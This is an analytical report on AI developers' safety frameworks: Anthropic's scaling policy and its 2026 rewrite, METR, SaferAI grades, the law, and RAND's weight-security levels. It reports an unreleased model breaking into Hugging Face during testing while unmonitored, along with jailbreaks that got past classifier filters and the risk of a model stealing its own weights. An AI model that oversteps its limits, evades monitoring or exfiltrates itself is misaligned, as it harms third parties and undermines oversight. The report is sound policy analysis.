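Karnofsky's best example of the first goal is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving help it should refuse. He believes Anthropic's protections on chemical and biological weapons would not have become as strong without "something very much like the RSP". Anthropic's researchers built Constitutional Classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, largely because the policy demanded strong protection.

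Building the filters was only part of the job. Engineers had to fit them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the companies that resell Claude to run the same filters. Most of these people had other priorities, but the policy gave them a public goal that the leadership supported and an official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job was to see that they met it. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

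Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky uses the episode to argue that the original design was wrong to assume a single line between safe and dangerous. The episode is also the best evidence that the policy affected conduct, because Anthropic accepted engineering costs and annoyed customers over a danger it could not demonstrate, when a company looking for reasons to do nothing could easily have avoided both.

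The security half of ASL-3 is less impressive. Anthropic says it amended a footnote on 14 May 2025 so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it narrowed the standard in the same month that the company declared the standard met. Karnofsky reports that staff had disagreed about what the standard required. He thinks Anthropic could not realistically have stopped skilled employees with authorised access in the time available, but could probably have met the easier target without some of its most prominent measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that the focus on protecting weights drew effort away from ordinary security.

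The next thresholds, which concerned help for state weapons programmes and the dramatic acceleration of AI research, caused more trouble. Staff generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model reached these thresholds, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of a model doing so within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. Declaring that a model had reached one of the thresholds would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable call.

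Some of this is supported by Anthropic's announcement on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for automating AI research. The company added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Such judgements are the most vulnerable to pressure. Painter also says that writing these policies leads companies to hire and spend on safety in ways they otherwise would not. He has seen several companies do this, so his evidence is broader than Karnofsky's. But METR thanked both men in its 2023 post for help with the framing and language, so they are hardly independent witnesses.

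### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the old policy, a capability threshold determined what Anthropic itself had to do. Anthropic now lists two sets of measures for each threshold, one it plans to take whatever others do and a more ambitious one it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the second set that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

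The difference between what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for developers is small for the biological threshold it has already dealt with. The company plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects this to satisfy its own recommendation. The difference is much larger for AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's own chief executive could not misuse it. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, AI monitoring of all critical development work and systematic checks on its models' behaviour, but it does not guarantee that the result will be safe.

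Anthropic reasons that total risk depends on every developer. If one company stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

Two new documents do much of what the old policy did. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for safeguards, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. A risk report, due every three to six months, covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. It assesses how much risk there is instead of whether a model has met a standard. Karnofsky expects staff to find it easier to be honest when a bad finding no longer forces the company to stop.

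Anthropic kept a conditional promise to delay. If it is clearly ahead in developing a research-accelerating model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. Both conditions depend on Anthropic's judgement of what its competitors are doing, and the company warns that it will often lack the information to tell.

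The rewrite also brought Anthropic closer to one part of METR's original proposal. If Anthropic decides to proceed despite high industry-wide risk, partly because other developers would proceed anyway, its risk report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When that argument is a major reason for the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company. METR had asked for similar candour in 2023, and Painter said a year before the rewrite that companies' duties in this situation still had to be worked out. But METR treated this justification as an exception that a developer would invoke with alarm, while Anthropic has made it an ordinary section of a regular report.

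### Objections and replies

The angriest response was about trust. In the discussion beneath Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He regards the change as a broken promise. One of the employees he cited, Evan Hubinger, had published "RSPs are pauses done right" in October 2023, which appears in LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023). Hubinger replied that he had only been explaining what the policy said, which was clear, and that whether Anthropic might change it was a separate question. He had always argued that the policies would work mainly by leading to regulation, an outcome he now considered very unlikely.

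Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. He still thinks critics should judge a revision on its merits, because companies that expect punishment for every change will be afraid to fix mistakes. That is reasonable advice for someone designing a policy, but it doesn't help people who relied on the old one, for example in deciding where to work. Habryka, who otherwise found Anthropic's staff evasive, made an exception for Karnofsky and said his position had been consistent over the years.

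Habryka also said that he had warned for years that Anthropic could not protect its models from state-backed hackers and would change the requirement before it applied. His warning was correct. Karnofsky, who helped design responsible scaling policies, admits that he had also doubted Anthropic could meet the requirement, at least if powerful AI arrived soon. He had supported demanding targets in 2023 partly because he assumed that companies knew what was achievable and would push back. The outside researchers relied on Anthropic to reject impractical ideas, but it evidently did not push back enough.

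Even the jailbreak defences are in dispute. Habryka estimated that it would take about ten hours to get a dangerous answer out of any current model, a trivial delay for someone building a biological weapon, though he had not looked into the matter for long. Another commenter pointed out that his example concerned a chemical weapon, which the safeguards did not cover at the time, and a member of the team behind that example agreed. The team later broke the biological filters too, with about 40 hours of work, and Anthropic then fixed the flaw. So the filters are a real obstacle, but skilled people can overcome them, and how much safety they add depends on whether attackers have those skills and can avoid detection while they try.

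Another worry is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI raised this in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, though it welcomed the roadmap and risk reports and, on balance, preferred honesty to promises that a company would not keep. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any frontier developer would pause for long on its own because of such a policy, so he sees little to lose by admitting it. If he is right, the old commitment would have failed as soon as it required a long pause. But even a doubtful promise gives employees and journalists something to hold a company to, and it is hard to know how much that mattered.

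The new policy doesn't force a company to write a good risk report or an ambitious roadmap. Karnofsky concedes this and is counting on competition, because outsiders can compare the documents and shame companies whose work is poor. The policy requires outside review only for significantly redacted reports on models capable of greatly accelerating research. He would have preferred the requirement to apply earlier, but says that reviewers with the right expertise and no conflicts of interest are hard to find and that Anthropic had almost no experience with such reviews.

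Habryka's broadest objection is that AI safety researchers put around 60% of the field's people and money, by his estimate, into plans built on tests and conditional commitments, when they could have argued directly for laws to slow AI development. Karnofsky disputes this history because interest in testing predated those plans and had other uses. He has also seen even less political support for slowing AI than for conditional rules. Elizabeth Barnes of METR replied that her organisation had taken few experienced technical researchers from other safety work, but she had to soften the claim after another commenter went through its staff list. Nobody in the exchange had good figures, but the objection draws attention to the other work people gave up to design company policies, which a study of influence can easily miss.

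### The policy up to December 2026

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy, with a commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Arguments from current evidence in place of fixed tests; new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two levels of threshold for AI research; new threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders no longer within the scope of ASL-3 security |
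| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Company plan separate from industry recommendations; no commitment to pause alone |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Same overall structure as version 3.0 |

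Anthropic kept the commitment to pause in both revisions of 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and the same words appear in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that was in force when the company activated ASL-3. Since the rewrite, Anthropic has made only smaller changes. After readers questioned the wording, it added in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which it could always have done without a policy.

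The other April change to the policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust some control over outside review, which partly addresses the complaint about the late trigger. Anthropic has also sought reviews before its own rules required them, and METR published assessments of parts of its February and August risk reports. There has been less time to judge the roadmap. By April Anthropic had met two of its goals, launching a set of security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both are useful, but neither tests whether the roadmap can make the company do something difficult. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the roadmap, the risk reports and the commitments that depend on competitors.

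In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive has since called a halt or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that it could build AI safely (Amodei, 2026). He wants legislation to slow development instead, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. In 2023, a failed test and a missing safeguard were supposed to stop a training run, but by November 2026, apart from its conditional promises about competitors, Anthropic would stop only if its leaders changed their minds about whether it could build AI safely.

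### How far the outside work mattered

Someone outside Anthropic had proposed the idea before the company adopted its policy, though perhaps not before it announced that it was planning one. The idea's path into the policy is unusually well documented, with named advisers, jointly developed tests and Anthropic's thanks in the policy itself. The policy also includes a replication threshold, which is distinctive of METR's research. METR's influence on the first version is therefore about as certain as this kind of influence can be. It is less clear how independent that influence was of Anthropic, because Karnofsky has a family tie to the company's founders.

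Influence on conduct is harder to establish, because the policy must have changed what Anthropic did and METR's work must have made a difference to the policy. Karnofsky claims that the policy made a difference on jailbreaks, and he may well be right. Whether METR made a difference to the policy is a separate question, and the March statement suggests that Anthropic might have written one with similar effects on its own. Crediting METR with everything the policy achieved ignores that possibility. To illustrate, an observer who is 80% confident that the policy produced the stronger defences, and 50% confident that it would not have done so without METR's work, should put the chance that METR's work made the difference at 40%.

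Most plausibly, METR and its advisers gave Anthropic's policy a more definite form, and probably an earlier date, and the policy then led the company to build at least one safeguard sooner or better than it otherwise would have. Anthropic also adopted the proposal's commitment to pause, but withdrew it after 29 months, when its leaders expected that it might soon apply. Karnofsky's list of the policy's effects includes no halted training runs. The commitment's main known effect on the company's conduct was the pressure he describes to find that models had not reached the threshold.

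## Safety frameworks at other developers and the ratings that grade them

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework. Researchers' arguments, other companies' example and government pressure probably all contributed, though how much each mattered varies between companies.

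### Researchers, rivals and governments

Google DeepMind left the clearest record of its influences. The acknowledgements in version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* thank METR for "contributing their expertise on Responsible Capability Scaling". A footnote on the first page cites a British government paper, METR's 2023 proposal, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework, which supports all three explanations.

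DeepMind's framework draws a good deal on the work of METR, Anthropic or both. Its autonomy threshold described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware, the danger METR specialised in. DeepMind also planned to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, with a safety margin to cover the gap between rounds. Anthropic's schedule was almost the same but required tests at every fourfold increase. DeepMind could have taken this design from Anthropic's published policy or from METR's advice. It also had relevant work of its own, including a post on an early warning system for new AI risks. Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, was one of the executives who led the project.

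DeepMind published the framework on 17 May 2024, just before an international AI summit in Seoul that probably influenced the date. The research probably shaped much of the framework's content.

The case that governance research influenced OpenAI rests mostly on timing. By December 2023, OpenAI had a rival's policy and METR's proposal to work from, and governments were discussing similar rules. Any of these could have prompted it to act. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes METR's term "autonomous replication and adaptation", but only among topics for further research, which have no thresholds.

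Government pressure is easiest to see among the companies that published later. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more have since joined them. Nine of the twelve frameworks appeared after that summit, many of them just before the next one, in Paris. In a talk on 9 February 2025, Painter said that companies had been publishing over the previous two days and that he expected more the next morning. DeepMind had released the second version of its framework a few days earlier, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported. This timing is hard to explain without the summit. But the pledge was useful to METR because, in Painter's words, it committed companies to "a very similar set of ideas". Most of these companies therefore published because governments asked them to, and governments could make a specific request because of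 METR's earlier work.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories of the pledge that had published no safety framework by late 2025, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

Some companies also copied from their rivals. Microsoft's highest threshold for autonomy describes a model that can "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs", the exact words DeepMind had used in 2024. Microsoft's threshold for cyberattacks shares the phrase "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains" with Anthropic's policy, and Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" resembles DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". The Microsoft matches are very unlikely to be coincidences, though the companies may have exchanged wording through an industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum.

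METR makes it easier for developers to copy from each other's frameworks. It collects the frameworks in one place and, according to its *Published company policies*, has written example drafts and offers to help developers with theirs. Painter has found that companies' security staff already know a lot about protecting systems and mostly want to know what other companies have promised. A company that copies a clause from a rival may therefore be using METR's work without having spoken to METR.

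### What the frameworks share

The latest edition of METR's survey, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), covers all twelve frameworks and looks for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 | |
| Accountability measures | 12 | |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
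| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The elements found in every framework are easy for a company to promise, and those that could force it to give up a release or a training run are less common. The survey used the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded the 2026 rewrite, so its count of companies prepared to halt development is now somewhat too high.

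METR records only whether an element is present, and the commitments it counts under the same element vary a lot. Microsoft says it will pause development and release if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. METR also credits OpenAI with conditions for halting release, but OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. DeepMind's entry for halting development consists of the conditions under which it will judge further development acceptable.

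xAI counts because it set two numerical limits. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Outsiders could check these numbers more easily than a promise to prevent "severe" harm. But the first one measures only how often the model refuses, so a model with dangerous knowledge could pass.

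Companies also measure danger against different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice create a biological threat compared with the tools available in 2021, and DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search. If "existing tools" includes other companies' AI models, Amazon's threshold will rise as those models improve, while OpenAI's will stay fixed.

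Small developers may also be unable to follow a framework that suits Google. Painter says that a team of fewer than 30 people can reach the frontier of AI research, and one person told him that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean stopping research and moving the whole team to security.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI loosened its safety framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the framework no longer covers persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through its terms of service, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring after release. OpenAI also said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Part of this change is in the labels, because "High" now describes a model's capability, and OpenAI still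 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the danger before release. But OpenAI now has more discretion over how much risk may remain.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" and stronger requirements for safeguards. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers' safety practices, reviewed the new version in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Its reviewer found the structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but wrote that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify a level of assurance.

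Google DeepMind published version 3.1, the latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), on 17 April. It adds thresholds for harm that is significant but not yet severe, and stronger security against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. A member of GovAI's team welcomed both additions in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), but noted that the framework still does not say who can block a release or when outside experts will take part.

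Other parts are weaker than in 2024, when DeepMind said that if a model triggered the tests before its safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development" or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. It now lists the considerations that would make the risk acceptable. DeepMind has also replaced its fixed testing schedule with a promise to do a full assessment before the first outside release of a new model, and again if a later version is substantially more capable. For misuse, it requires safeguards on use only when people outside Google will have access.

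One of those considerations is what other companies have done. DeepMind may decide that its security is adequate if it matches the security of other models with similar abilities. It may also conclude that a release adds little risk because similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. OpenAI's clause on critical risk relies on the same reasoning, which can be sound in a single case. But suppose one company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. A second can argue that its slightly safer model adds little risk, and a third can then point to both. Even if each is right about its own release, the industry ends up close to the standard of the least careful company.

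Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI also no longer have thresholds for a model that can copy and support itself, the danger METR specialised in. All three have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research.

### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide what its highest threshold, called Critical, required in practice. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

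On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached this level. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. In response to both, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also introduced monitoring that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

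These decisions were burdensome, but the break-in might have led to most of them even without a framework. The threshold explains one measure better than the break-in does. OpenAI required monitoring during training and evaluation for all its most capable models when they used tools, but once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. This is fairly good evidence that the framework changed OpenAI's conduct. The evidence for the influence of outside research is weaker, since nobody has shown how much it contributed to OpenAI's decision to adopt thresholds.

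The episode also exposed gaps. The model that broke into Hugging Face was not being monitored because OpenAI had underestimated it, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI also continued some training and testing of Astra in environments that met its new security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical. Whether OpenAI had halted development as promised depends on when the threshold applied and whether the safeguards it was still introducing were enough, both of which OpenAI decides.

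The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In August, OpenAI promised to revise its safety framework and to involve outside organisations as its approach developed. It described its layers of safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, but had apparently not published a new version of the framework by early December.

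### SaferAI's grades

METR's survey shows which commitments developers have made, and SaferAI has tried to measure how substantial they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from an earlier SaferAI scheme that draws on aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries.

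The criteria fall into four dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it would know it had reached that limit. Ideally, the company pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for safeguards and explains why meeting the standard keeps the risk tolerable. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and whether they keep working. Risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

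The graders gave each company a percentage on each criterion, 780 marks in all, and supported every mark with quotations, their reasons and a suggestion for improvement. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what they call a peer ceiling, by taking the best mark that any company achieved on each criterion. For example, suppose there are two equally weighted criteria. One company scores 80% and 10%, an average of 45%, and another scores 20% and 60%, an average of 40%. The ceiling combines the 80% and the 60%, which gives 70%, well above either company. For the real frameworks the ceiling was 54%, three times the median:

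| Dimension | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The overall ceiling is the unweighted average of the four ceilings in the table, which suggests that the dimensions carry about equal weight. Companies could improve most on governance, perhaps because other industries have already worked out how to do it. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Even the best analysis practices in use are poor. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers.

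The ceiling is useful for answering the complaint that critics want the impossible, because companies will struggle to call a promise impractical if another company already makes it. But it does not prove that a single company, especially a small one, could make all the promises at once. The true figure may also be a little lower, because taking the highest of twelve marks on every criterion tends to select marks that the graders set too generously.

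Stelling and colleagues warn that a framework may not reflect what a company does, that they graded whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that the grades involve judgement. A company with strict unpublished rules could score badly, while one that ignores its own framework could score well. Grades are also a poor guide to how long a commitment will last. Anthropic ranked first, but within months it withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally.

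SaferAI also designed the scheme on which the criteria are based. A rising score would therefore mean that companies were moving towards SaferAI's idea of good risk management, which is only indirect evidence of safety. The criteria may still be sound, and others can challenge individual marks because the reasoning is published. Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't measure how much of the danger it has dealt with. The graders say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

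### Do grades change conduct?

Ratings could influence developers in several ways. Stelling and colleagues point to research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. A company's safety staff can also use detailed marks to identify what to ask for, and regulators can use them to see where voluntary promises are weak.

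Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework, published after SaferAI's study, is a small test of SaferAI's influence. It adds a section on governance, the dimension where SaferAI had found the most room for improvement. New legal duties are a better explanation for this section than SaferAI's grade. The section is a single paragraph that names no decision-maker, and a developer trying to meet SaferAI's criteria would be unlikely to write it that way. DeepMind's change log and list of outside influences don't mention SaferAI, but the list includes a document Anthropic wrote to comply with Californian law.

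Grades based on documents also reward better documents, so a company could raise its score by describing a risk officer's duties in detail, regardless of how much authority the officer had. Some other ratings cover more than frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, the AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, uses 33 indicators across six areas, and AI Lab Watch also covered many other safety practices. These ratings are more likely to identify a company whose practices are worse than its documents suggest, but they cover each framework in less detail.

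Anyone looking for SaferAI's influence can at least compare a company's next version with the suggestions that SaferAI published beside each mark.

### Frameworks required by law

Some frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets its thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In Europe, companies can meet similar duties by following the EU's code of practice.

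California's law leaves most of a framework's content to the company. The provisions that METR quotes require a company to explain its approach to thresholds but do not set them. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fine is small for a frontier developer, but it gives lawyers a reason to prefer phrases such as "as appropriate" to the firm promises that earn higher grades from SaferAI.

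Perhaps for this reason, some companies now keep a compliance document separate from their safety framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. GovAI's reviewer thought the separation unnecessary and was tentatively pleased that DeepMind had kept to one framework.

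The law has nevertheless changed which risks OpenAI covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the four risks that the European code specifies. Harmful manipulation is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI removed from its own framework 13 months earlier.

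## RAND's security levels for protecting model weights

Eleven of the twelve safety frameworks in METR's survey promise to protect model weights, but such a promise means little unless it specifies which attackers the security should stop. In 2024 RAND proposed five numbered security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. Because the levels are numbered, RAND's influence on company documents is unusually easy to trace, though its influence on the security itself is much harder to see.

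### What a thief would gain

A model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, are the product of everything its developer spent on computing power, data and research. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. Someone who stole the weights would need only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights might reveal. RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief could then use the model without restrictions or monitoring, and the developer could not take it back. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model among the most capable of its time.

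Weights are also easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and few tasks require anyone to read the whole file, whereas many employees need to know the model's architecture and an engineer can remember it. RAND's advice does not cover models whose weights the developer has already published.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed current and former staff of frontier developers, six national security officials, six security industry specialists and two insider threat experts.

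The researchers first sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill. They then listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, most of which attackers had already used against other targets. Experts scored how feasible each method was for each category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it was meant to stop. For example, if a method scored 1 for the three weakest categories and 3 for the fourth, the defence against it would first appear at level 4. Eight of the methods were likely to be feasible only for the two strongest categories, so a company that thinks only about criminals could easily overlook them.

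| Level | Attackers it should stop in most cases | What it takes, in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Industry best practice, applied everywhere |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Much tighter access to weights, with two independent layers of security |
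| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Critical protections built into hardware, with four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation of weights not in production use, with eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND therefore described its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and left security teams to adapt them.

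### The levels in company documents

Google DeepMind used the scale before RAND had finished it. The first version of its safety framework, from 17 May 2024, had five security levels of its own, numbered 0 to 4, and gave approximate RAND equivalents for all but the lowest. It cited RAND's 2023 interim report because RAND did not announce the final one until 30 May, in its newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024). In February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added a recommended security level for each capability threshold, drawing on what it called "wider research". By April 2026 it had adopted RAND's numbering.

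The table below compares the security passages that METR collected in December 2025, updated with the 2026 frameworks from Anthropic and DeepMind. It omits Naver, whose framework makes no commitment to protect model weights.

| Developer | RAND in the security passages | Level or target |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Named, with its levels | "2+" for misuse, SL3 and SL4 for automated AI research |
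| Anthropic | Named, with one level | SL4 at two thresholds, as a recommendation to the industry |
| Magic | Named | Measures "based on recommendations" in the report, but no numbered level |
| Microsoft | Not named, but some wording matches | Protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" for high-risk models |
| xAI | Not named | Protection against "a motivated non-state actor" |
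| G42 | Not named | Four levels of its own |
| Meta | Not named | Three levels of its own, based mainly on who has access |
| Amazon, Cohere, NVIDIA, OpenAI | Not named | Security measures without a scale of attackers |

Companies with their own scales are hard to compare with the rest because their level numbers don't match RAND's. G42's level 2 is meant to make theft "highly unlikely" even by state-sponsored groups, which RAND's scale does not cover until SL4. DeepMind's original level 1 was roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3.

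Microsoft's framework matches RAND's wording most closely. Both define defence in depth as "multiple layers of security controls that provide redundancy in case some controls fail". Microsoft very probably copied this definition from RAND, unless both copied it from someone else, but the idea is common in computer security and Microsoft's engineers did not need to learn it from RAND. Microsoft also mentions "high-trust developer environments", a term from DeepMind's 2024 framework, so whoever drafted the passage seems to have had both documents at hand.

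RAND's grouping of attackers is better evidence that it influenced the substance of company policies. RAND put disgruntled employees in the same category as crime syndicates because defending against each costs about the same, although the defenses only partly overlap. Another researcher could reasonably have separated them, but Microsoft groups them the same way. So did Anthropic's 2025 policy, which listed criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees among the thieves that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop.

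RAND also has known links to the companies. RAND's researchers advised Anthropic on its 2023 security measures. RAND thanked Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, and Vijay Bolina for contributing to the report. DeepMind also thanked Bolina for contributing to its framework. Painter, whose team at METR helps companies write these policies, said in 2025 that the report had been "very influential" on many of them.

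This is strong evidence that RAND gave several companies a vocabulary and a way to set targets. DeepMind even applies the levels to the danger of a model stealing its own weights. RAND had not designed them for that, but DeepMind considers them "the most useful reference in this area". Companies also influenced RAND, which wrote its levels to fit the safety frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published. RAND thought those frameworks lacked concrete plans for security.

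The evidence of RAND's influence also doesn't show that any company improved its defences, because a company can adopt a scale by relabelling what it already does. Google DeepMind specifies that it has adopted RAND's security goals but not the measures RAND listed for reaching them. In 2024 it attached RAND's level numbers to measures that included Google's own chips and workstations, and Google may have planned some of these measures anyway.

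Companies knew that theft was a danger without RAND telling them. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* describes Clinton's concern about it and a recent White House order requiring developers to document how they protected their weights. The weights were also expensive, so developers had a commercial reason to protect them. Without RAND, they would probably still have promised to secure their weights, but in terms that were harder to compare.

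### What Anthropic did

The best evidence of how developers behave comes from Anthropic, where Karnofsky credits the company's safety policy with a "concerted effort" to reach the ASL-3 security standard. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says the policy led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster, which he considers clearly good. He says it also led the company to concentrate more on protecting weights and to put much more work into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, but he doesn't consider either of these effects clearly good.

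Limits on outgoing data work because weights are so large. For example, a thief copying one terabyte at ten megabytes a second would finish in about 28 hours. At a hundredth of that speed, it would take almost four months, giving defenders far more time to notice. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. RAND included a hardware version only at SL4. Anthropic therefore prioritized one of the report's most disputed measures while working towards a standard below SL4. Karnofsky thinks this was a fairly good bet.

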